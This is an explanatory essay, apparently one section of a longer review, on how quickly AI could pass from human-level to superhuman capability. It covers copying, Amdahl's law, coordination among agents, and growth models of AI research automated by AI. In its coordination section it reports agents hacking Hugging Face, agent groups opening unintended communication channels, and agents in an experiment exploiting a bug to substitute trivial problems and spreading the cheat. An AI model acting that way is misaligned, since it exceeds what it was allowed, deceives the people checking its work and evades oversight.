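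All this depends on a check that is better than the model, which is easy to provide in chess and often possible in programming and mathematics. Humans judge theories of history and political decisions, and a system that learns to satisfy them may stop improving at the limit of what they can recognise as good. Genewein and colleagues treat the lack of scalable tests for superhuman work as an open problem that could slow or stop progress. A human ceiling is therefore a realistic possibility for the parts of ASI that nobody can check automatically, though it would come from the judges rather than the machine. A related hypothesis, the abstraction barrier, concerns whether such systems can form new concepts at all.

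### Whether progress could halt exactly at the human level

Genewein and colleagues conclude that, if AGI is possible, AI progress is unlikely to stall exactly at the human level. They write that this would require several obstacles to turn out to be hard barriers at once. The obstacles they identify include the exhaustion of good training data, the cost of computing power, the limits of current neural networks, the growing difficulty of research, the abstraction barrier, the lack of tests for superhuman work, and a deliberate slowdown. They think progress is more likely to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, but they say their confidence is low.

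The argument is that several barriers would be needed at once because progress could continue around any one of them. If individual systems stop improving, their owners can run more copies and organise them into groups. If computing power stops growing, better algorithms can partly compensate. Progress would halt only if individual and collective abilities both stopped improving at about the same level, which would look like a coincidence.

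This argument holds only if the barriers are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that individual systems stall at the human level and a 30 per cent chance that groups of them add little. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 9 per cent, but if one cause would produce both, it is 30 per cent. One plausible common cause is that only humans can judge the work, which would leave both better models and larger groups of models without a reliable signal to improve on. Dependence on human data and human judges would also stop progress near the human level, so a halt there would be less of a coincidence than the argument implies. Governments might also deliberately stop progress at that level because they fear more capable systems. They would have to restrict both the training of better models and the number of copies, but a single political decision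 could cover both.

It is also doubtful that median-level AGIs could pass the human limit by working in groups, since many copies may never match a research field. Genewein and colleagues have this kind of AGI in mind, so their argument is weakest at the start of their interval.

Finally, AI progress is unlikely to stop at almost any precise level, including exactly the human one. But the range between the median adult and a group of 20,000 coordinated experts is wide, and a system with uneven abilities could stall at different points in it for different skills. The arguments against a human ceiling make it unlikely that the best human is the limit of what machines can do. They give much less reason to rule out a long period in which AI remains somewhere in that range, with AGI in use but ASI not yet developed.

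## Estimates of what speed and copying add to a human-level system

Even if individual AI systems stopped improving at the human level, their owners could still run more copies at once, run each one faster, and share what one copy learnt with all the others. Some writers conclude that AGI would amount to ASI without anyone building a smarter model, because a large enough group of fast human-level systems would outperform any human organisation. Such a group would be an example of what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

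Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a popular version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He wrote that whoever creates the first human-level system could use the computing power that created it to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He argued that this many copies could overpower humanity even if none was smarter than a human.

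Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of AI copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work a year, 50 times the 200,000 that Genewein's ASI has to beat. But Amodei assumes copies that are smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, well above a median-level AGI, whereas Karnofsky's argument needs only human-level ability.

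The number of copies depends on how much computation each one needs, which nobody knows for a system that doesn't exist yet. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, projects that developers could carry out training runs of about 10^29 arithmetic operations by 2030. If a copy working at human speed needed 10^15 operations per second, that much computation would run about 3 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much because it had to reason at length about every step, only about 32,000 could run.

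### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones. All of them grow with computing power:

- Input and output speed: today's LLMs can take in several books within seconds.
- Processing speed: more hardware can shorten each step of thought or allow several lines of thought at once.
- Memory: a system can keep far more in working memory than a person can, and current ones have already memorised large parts of the internet.
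- Independence from particular hardware: a system can move to a faster or more economical computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Lossless copying: besides duplicating a system with its memories, an owner can keep a backup and restore it later.
- Shared experience: copies can exchange complete records of what they did, and identical copies can even pool the parameter changes that come from learning.

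Together, the last two would let an owner give one copy many lifetimes of simulated practice in a speciality and then duplicate it, whereas human organisations have to train every specialist separately. Current LLMs benefit less from shared experience, because their parameters normally stay fixed while they work. Their copies can share notes but can't gain a new skill until the next round of training. Genewein and colleagues add that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to decide well.

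A million copies of a system running at a hundred times human speed can do as much work as 100 million copies at human speed, provided the work can be done in parallel. When each step of a problem depends on the one before, only running faster saves time.

### How fast the number of copies could grow

Genewein and colleagues make a more cautious starting assumption than Karnofsky. In their example, AGI is at first so expensive that only 1,000 copies can run, and the model itself never gets better. The only thing that grows is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They estimate its growth from three yearly factors:

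1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10, so the 1,000 copies become 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five. Instead of 100 million copies, there could be a million that each run 100 times as fast.

The table's last column shows how the factors affect the time until 200,000 copies can run at human speed. Those copies could do 200,000 person-years of work in a year. If they were expert-level and cooperated perfectly, the time in that column would be roughly the interval between AGI and ASI from copying alone.

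| Assumption | Growth per year | Copies after five years | Time to reach 200,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, which Genewein and colleagues cite | 25× | 9.8 billion | 1.6 years |
| Genewein and colleagues' rounded estimate | 10× | 100 million | 2.3 years |
| Spending on hardware stops rising | 4.5× | 1.8 million | 3.5 years |
| Only algorithms improve | 3× | 243,000 | 4.8 years |

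The hardware factor is the most certain of the three, since computing power per dollar has grown at about this rate for six decades. Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest to measure. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of 3, but they also cite a more recent estimate of about 6, which would raise the combined factor from 11.25 to 22.5.

Spending is easier to measure but may be the first factor to stop growing. If its spending grew 2.5-fold each year, a company that now spends $10 billion on hardware would be spending almost $1 trillion in five years. Epoch AI thinks scaling will probably continue until 2030, when, on current trends, each computer cluster for training the most advanced models would cost more than $100 billion.

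Two further assumptions make the estimate generous. The first is that running a model becomes more efficient as quickly as training one does. Researchers usually measure the efficiency of algorithms by the computation needed to train a model to a given level, and the computation needed to run it need not fall at the same rate. The second is that the owner devotes all the growth to running more copies, although training new models, research experiments and paying customers compete for the same machines.

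*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* discusses essays in which the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the cost of longer tasks for AI agents may be growing faster than the tasks' length. An agent here is an LLM that carries out a task in many steps, usually with tools. If Ord is right, fewer copies can each do a year of human work than can each do an hour of it.

### Amdahl's law

Extra thinking can't shorten the parts of a project that aren't thinking, such as waiting for experiments. The formula for the effect of this waiting, 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s), is a case of Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a computation that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If 20 days of a 100-day project can't be shortened, a thousandfold speed-up reduces the other 80 days to about two hours. The project still takes a little over 20 days,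 so it is only about five times as fast.

| Share that cannot speed up | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |

If 20 per cent of the work cannot be sped up, making the rest ten times faster achieves most of the possible gain. If that fixed share is only 5 per cent, a thousandfold speed-up of the rest makes the work as a whole almost twenty times faster, so the size of the fixed share matters a lot. It includes growing cells and following patients in biology, and waiting for training runs in AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect those AI experiments to become larger as the field advances.

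Amodei accepts that the outside world would slow his AI geniuses down. He expects them to think up to 100 times as fast as people but to speed up biology only tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. In Amdahl's formula, a tenfold gain at 100 times human speed means that about 9 per cent of the work cannot be sped up. Amodei also thinks the geniuses would find ways around such limits over time, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps.

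The main weakness of Amdahl's law as an argument against rapid progress is that it assumes a fixed project. A laboratory with a million extra researchers would choose different projects. It could analyse old data much more thoroughly, run simulations before starting lab work, or prepare a thousand experiments to run side by side while the first one is still under way. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about parallel computers in 1988, observing that people with bigger machines tend to attempt bigger problems. A large number of AI systems could therefore produce far more science in a year than the table implies, even though any particular drug trial would take almost as long as before.

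### What coordination costs

Even work that divides into parts needs someone to hand out the parts and combine the results. If every member of a group had to talk to every other, a group of 20 would have 190 pairs and a group of 200,000 would have about 20 billion. Human organisations avoid this with layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could manage with fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. But if 200,000 copies each sent a 500-word report, their coordinator would have 100 million words to read. It could have other copies summarise the reports first, but that would bring back some of the layers.

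Coordination has been a problem with far smaller groups. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, first let its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file that each agent locked while using it. Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling Long-Running Autonomous Coding* (2026) that 20 agents did only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. Under this arrangement, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The browser worked as a proof of concept, but Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software". That swarm also struggled to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone.

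Anthropic had more success with a task that is easy to divide. In its research system, a lead agent sends several others to search for information in parallel. The company reported in 2025 that this group did 90 per cent better than a single agent on an internal test. The group used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) as an ordinary chat, whereas single agents use about four times as many, so the improvement took nearly four times the tokens of a single agent.

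Academic experiments also show that the gains from adding agents level off. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) tested networks of more than a thousand agents. On average, the networks outperformed every system they were compared with, but the quality of their work followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and then flattening. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Li and Gu ran agents that all used the same model and worked one after another. Across a range of tasks, each additional agent tended to help less, and performance did not always rise with the number of agents. Li and Gu attribute this to coordination overhead and find the same tendency when agents debate instead.

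Genewein and colleagues describe a trade-off in research on groups of agents, which includes Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026). More agents can finish a task sooner, but they use more tokens in total. How favourable the trade-off is depends on whether the task divides into parallel parts and how the group is organised. Genewein and colleagues also discuss markets, in which agents coordinate through prices and auctions, as an alternative to central planning. *Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi and colleagues, belongs to this line of work, which goes back to Eric Baum's research in the 1990s on intelligence as an economy of agents.

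These results come from systems that nobody designed for large-scale teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) says that many groups of agents rely on elaborate prompts to work together, and predicts that developers will train models to cooperate instead. Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Genewein and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. They write that groups of agents regularly start to coordinate when standard ways of reaching a goal fail, and that this may open unintended communication channels.

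Fast communication spreads bad ideas as well as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Human researchers also commit fraud, but their methods don't usually spread to colleagues within hours.

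### Why identical copies may add little

A group of people benefits from the fact that its members know different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model share the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose that N copies estimate the same quantity, their estimates are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

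N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula again, with ρ in place of the fixed share and N in place of the speed-up. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent estimators, and a million copies are worth no more than that.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to measure this for real groups. The effect is named after the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. A developer can use two numbers from a small trial run, c and β (beta), to estimate how many of N agents contribute independent evidence. If β is close to zero, the group has a hard ceiling and further agents add practically nothing, but if β is positive, more agents still help. Developers can use the same scale to compare remedies, such as mixing models with different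 designs or letting each agent see only a few of the others' answers.

According to *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025), a group of different models could reach a level of performance that no single model could reach at any size. But this is the limit of what a group can achieve, and a real group can reach it only if it recognises which of its members is right.

Correlation between copies matters most when they all answer the same question. It matters less when they divide the work, because identical copies can read different papers or test different parts of a program without any loss. It matters again when they choose what to work on, because if 200,000 copies all find the same approach promising, they may neglect the one that would have succeeded.

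Developers can give copies different instructions or train them on different experience, though Genewein and colleagues say the specialisation in today's groups is often superficial. They believe most gains so far come from parallel work. They consider it an open question whether groups of copies can achieve the kind of synergy that diverse human teams do.

### Whether a median crowd can replace an exceptional mind

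One reason to think many copies of a human-level system could amount to ASI is that large projects rarely depend on one person. Copies can also make many attempts at the same problem. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof, five million independent attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one. A median-level system could also improve. If it could learn as people do and ran at 100 times human speed, it could complete ten years of study in about five weeks, and its owner could then copy the trained system. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would fall short of ASI.

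The case against is that some problems can't be divided among copies, and that a million attempts are useless if none has any chance of success. A million people who all lack the concepts to understand a physics problem won't solve it. The copies also have to recognise the right answer, which is hard when no program can check it. The argument from five weeks of study also assumes that the system can learn from experience, an ability current LLMs largely lack, and that study would make a median mind exceptional, which it doesn't do for most people.

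A 1999 chess game provides a small test of the two views. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Several strong young players advised them, and they had about a day for each move. The team played far better than its average member could have, and Kasparov found the game exceptionally demanding, but he won after 62 moves.

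Genewein and colleagues also think it is more useful to ask which tasks groups can become superhuman at. In software, literature searches and problems whose answers a program can check, a large group of median-level systems could achieve a lot, provided that each has some chance of success. Research as a whole is harder because it also involves choosing questions and judging results. To become superhuman at it, even 200,000 expert-level copies would have to cooperate far better than today's agents do.

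## Growth models of AI research done by AI

The estimates of speed and copying assumed that AI software keeps improving at its recent pace, whoever does the research. If the copies took over AI research, every improvement would enlarge the workforce working on the next one. I. J. Good relied on this feedback in 1965 when he argued that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion".

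Toby Ord, who quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good takes for granted that the process can be repeated. But repetition isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and that the first design takes one month and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The improvements never stop, but ten generations take 85 years and produce a machine only 2.6 times as good as the first. Good therefore also has to assume that the machines' growing design ability will more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

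Growth models turn this premise into a condition that researchers can try to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists and AI researchers, warn against confusing three possibilities. The first is that AI becomes able to do AI research as well as humans at the same cost. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. The third is an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities rising towards infinity in a finite time. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, and acceleration may stop after a short spurt.

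### Three ways for AI to improve AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive self-improvement and compare each with a process that made humans more capable.

- **Code and designs.** AI systems write better training code or design better networks and chips for their successors. The human counterpart is genetic evolution. It works slowly in humans, but AI systems can edit their own "genes" within minutes, so this route may matter much more for them.
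- **Data.** AI systems produce proofs, programs and worked solutions that they or their successors can reuse. The human counterpart is culture. AlphaZero improved in this way, by training on games it had played against itself, while its design stayed the same.
- **Specialisation.** A group divides its work, becomes more efficient and invests what it saves in further growth. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

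All three need a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Without one, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. Using extra computation to check and refine the output may prevent this.

Most growth models describe improvement through code and designs, because researchers can measure how much computation a new algorithm saves. But the boundary between algorithms and data is blurred, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

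### The standard model

The usual model adapts a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort speeds progress up by only 62 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
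- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort achieves.

As long as humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R and adjusting the constant gives

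growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are therefore above 1 when progress speeds up and below 1 when it slows down. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it also equals 1 when λ = β.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), and the time needed for the next doubling is divided by the same factor. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total of 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the first, so in the idealised model infinitely many doublings occur within that period. With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before.

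| Doublings of A | Total gain | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | About 1 million-fold | 7.2 | 20 | 273 |

The table gives times as multiples of how long the first doubling takes. After five doublings, the slowest case has taken only about twice as long as the fastest, but after twenty it has taken almost 40 times as long. The value of r therefore matters much less for forecasting a thirtyfold gain (about five doublings) than a millionfold gain (about twenty).

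The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. Researchers usually assume λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is also 1.2, but each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, so the acceleration is gentler.

### Why growth would level off

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite capability. The curve may fit early progress well and then fail as the system approaches a limit. Hardware and algorithms can improve only until they reach the best possible design, and a system may also lack training data on some subjects.

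These limits might be far away. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden assume that software efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million (about 20 doublings) and ten quadrillion after AI takes over AI research. Nobody has found the algorithms that would achieve this, and the wide range is a sign of how little anyone knows about the ceiling.

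The time one round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the *generation time*, probably matters sooner. The standard model treats improvement as continuous, but developers actually design a system, train it and only then use it to work on its successor. If every round took at least three months, there would be at most four a year, and four finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Ord proves that capability can go to infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

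The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the infinite series ends after four years. But chip factories cannot produce new generations of chips at ever shorter intervals.

With r = 1.2, if the first doubling took six months, doublings would take three months after five rounds and about three weeks after fifteen. If training a new AI model still took three months, each generation would have to bring several doublings at once to match the growth model. Ord thinks it quite plausible that AI progress would instead start at the pace set by human researchers and speed up as automation shortened each round. It would then continue at a fast but constant rate once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally flatten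 out near some ceiling.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also discuss the fact that training a model from scratch takes months, and find possible workarounds that would still permit a runaway loop. Some improvements don't require a new model. Ord notes that an AI system could redesign the software around a finished model within seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

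Ord also points out that, because A measures efficiency, the standard model describes a "labour explosion", an ever larger workforce of the same quality. He regards this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could try to make their successors more intelligent as well, and he considers the lack of a model for this an important gap.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

In the standard model, progress gets harder whenever β is above zero, and history supports this. Genewein and colleagues cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that sustaining Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same tendency in other fields and concluded that ideas are generally getting harder to find.

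In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom assume sustained, accelerating growth without giving enough evidence for such a strong claim. His objections include the growing difficulty of research, bottlenecks, physical limits and fields in which huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption.

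Moore's law is a weaker example for Thorstad's case than it looks. Over four decades or so, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so r is about 5 on this crude measure. r can therefore be far above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. Researchers don't deserve all the credit, though, because Moore's law also depended on rising investment in factories. Better chips also didn't do the research.

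Ord's paper gives a reason for caution about the argument from steady gains. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so equal gains in rating multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. Steady progress in rating is therefore exponential progress in the odds of winning, and nobody has shown which scale measures intelligence.

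Thorstad's demand for evidence is still reasonable, especially for claims about dozens of doublings. But a model of the interval between AGI and ASI may need far fewer. Fewer than eight doublings of efficiency would turn 1,000 copies into the 200,000 that could do the work of Genewein's expert group.

Genewein and colleagues respond to the argument that research keeps getting harder by comparing how quickly human and AI researchers can be added. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes many years, but the owner of an AI system could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They add that the comparison covers only the thinking, because AI researchers still have to run experiments.

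### Estimates of r

If software efficiency grows at a roughly constant rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that r is 1, assuming that efficiency triples every year and that research effort, a mixture of staff and computing power for experiments, does too.

They also list other published estimates of progress in software efficiency. The last column of the table shows the result of their calculation for each estimate, still assuming that effort triples every year.

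| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and research effort is just as uncertain as efficiency. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. If total effort had only doubled each year, the third row would give an r of 1.6. If effort is now growing much faster because companies use so much AI in research, r is lower than the table shows.

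Other researchers have used longer histories. Eth and Davidson think the evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more sceptical in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability that r is above 1, but Ho and Whitfill think these estimates rest on weak data and on models that omit important factors. They recommend controlled experiments instead.

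Davidson and Houlden modelled what happens to progress once AI does all AI research, running their model many times with different assumptions about the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the ceiling. At least three years of ordinary AI progress fitted into one year in about 60 per cent of the runs, and at least ten years did in about 20 per cent. They treat these shares as probabilities, but the shares depend largely on their judgements about the inputs, so a reader who starts from a lower r will get a lower probability.

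The model also assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, since the number of useful tasks researchers can do at once is limited. The estimates of λ come from human research, so they are weak evidence about a million AI researchers working in one field. The essay still considers an explosion probable if research is automated, but argues that the usual evidence for this is weaker than people assume.

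### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The standard model treats research effort as thinking alone. But AI researchers also spend much of their time training trial models, which takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If research needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, adding a million researchers without adding computing power achieves very little.

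Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), to measure how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If researchers' time becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to computing power and the company then uses about 5 per cent more of that time per unit of computing power, σ is about 0.5. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

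A standard formula shows how much depends on this number. Let L be the amount of researchers' work and E the computing power for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Research effort is then

R = (½ L^k + ½ E^k)^(1/k), where k = 1 − 1/σ.

If L grows a thousandfold and E stays the same, R grows about 270-fold when σ is 2 and about 32-fold when σ is 1 (the formula's limiting case). When σ is 0.5, R only doubles, and no further increase in L can raise it beyond that. This case is Amdahl's law with a fixed share of one half. Once R stops growing, the feedback ends, and with β = 1 each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

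Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power at leading AI companies. Researchers and computing power were substitutes in one version of their calculation, but complements in the other, which accounted for experiments growing along with the largest models. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

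Growth in R depends heavily on whether better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If each doubling of A halves the computation needed for a trial run, a fixed stock of computers can run twice as many trials, and R can keep growing in proportion to A even if σ is low. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, the number of trials can't grow this way, and the fixed stock of computers limits R when σ is low.

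Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by the smaller of that computing power and A, the level of the algorithms. With 10 units of computing power, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 10, and after that only more computing power helps. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another explanation for the finding, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because companies kept building larger computers. If the supply of computing power had been fixed, researchers might have looked for other kinds of improvements.

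### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

The standard model describes a future in which AI does all the research. Today AI does part of it, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how the loop tightens as that part grows, with each advance in software speeding up a larger share of the work. Cunningham and colleagues have a condition for this partly automated stage. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

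r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set r at 1 and the third factor at about 6.5, which means that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing the older model with the newer one raised its research productivity by that much.

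The observed effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point, and meeting the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain.

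They conclude that current feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the effect per point can rise past the threshold even if r stays the same. They have almost no direct evidence on how capability affects research effort, and the 9 per cent comes from comparing a survey answer with an assumed starting point of no gain. The result is useful mainly because it identifies a quantity that AI companies could measure and publish.

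Their paper also describes how an acceleration might stay confined to some abilities. AI systems may learn quickly to optimise algorithms, where a test shows at once whether a change worked, and more slowly to do work that is hard to check. Progress in software efficiency could then accelerate while the other abilities that ASI needs lag behind. An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI improves only one of two processes that each use half of the computing power, the total computing power needed can never fall by more than half.

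### Feedback through chips and money

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. Better AI can improve software, chip technology or chip production. The two chip loops are slower than the software loop because they require new equipment and factories.

The feedback loops can reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns, even when no single effect would be enough. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent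 of research elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough, but whether it would is uncertain.

Better models already bring AI companies more revenue and investment, which they spend on chips. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Assuming a fixed stock of computers is therefore a useful way to test whether software alone can sustain acceleration, but it doesn't describe current conditions.

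### What the models imply for the interval

The comparison uses the copying scenario from the previous section, in which an owner starts with 1,000 expert-level copies and reaches ASI, by Genewein's standard, once 200,000 can run. The copies replace the human AI researchers at the start, and software efficiency initially keeps tripling every year. β is 1 in every row that uses the growth model.

| Assumption about AI research | Interval with fixed hardware | Interval if hardware grows 3.3-fold a year |
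|---|---|---|
| Feedback with r = 1.2 | 3.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Feedback with r = 1 | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| Feedback with r = 0.7 | 11.8 years | 1.9 years |
| Experiments limit everything, so effort grows only with hardware (λ = 1) | About 180 years | 2.3 years |
| No feedback; software keeps tripling every year | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |

With fixed hardware, the interval ranges from three years to far longer than anyone plans for, depending mostly on r. If hardware keeps growing at its recent pace, the interval is between one and two and a half years under every assumption. In this scenario, the dispute about r matters a great deal if chips become scarce or governments restrict them, and little otherwise.

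If the AI researchers start at four times the recent pace, the first three intervals with fixed hardware shrink to a quarter of their length, and the interval for r = 1.2 falls to about nine months. Davidson and Houlden think the initial speed-up could be anywhere from 2-fold to 32-fold, so uncertainty about it matters at least as much as uncertainty about r.

All these figures depend on an expert-level AGI whose copies cooperate almost perfectly and get all the computers. A median-level AGI couldn't replace AI researchers, so it wouldn't start the loop. The owner might also use the gains to train better models rather than run more copies. By Cunningham's figures, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would add about 34 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody knows how many points separate an expert-level system from ASI.

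## Theoretical arguments on whether systems trained on human data can form new concepts

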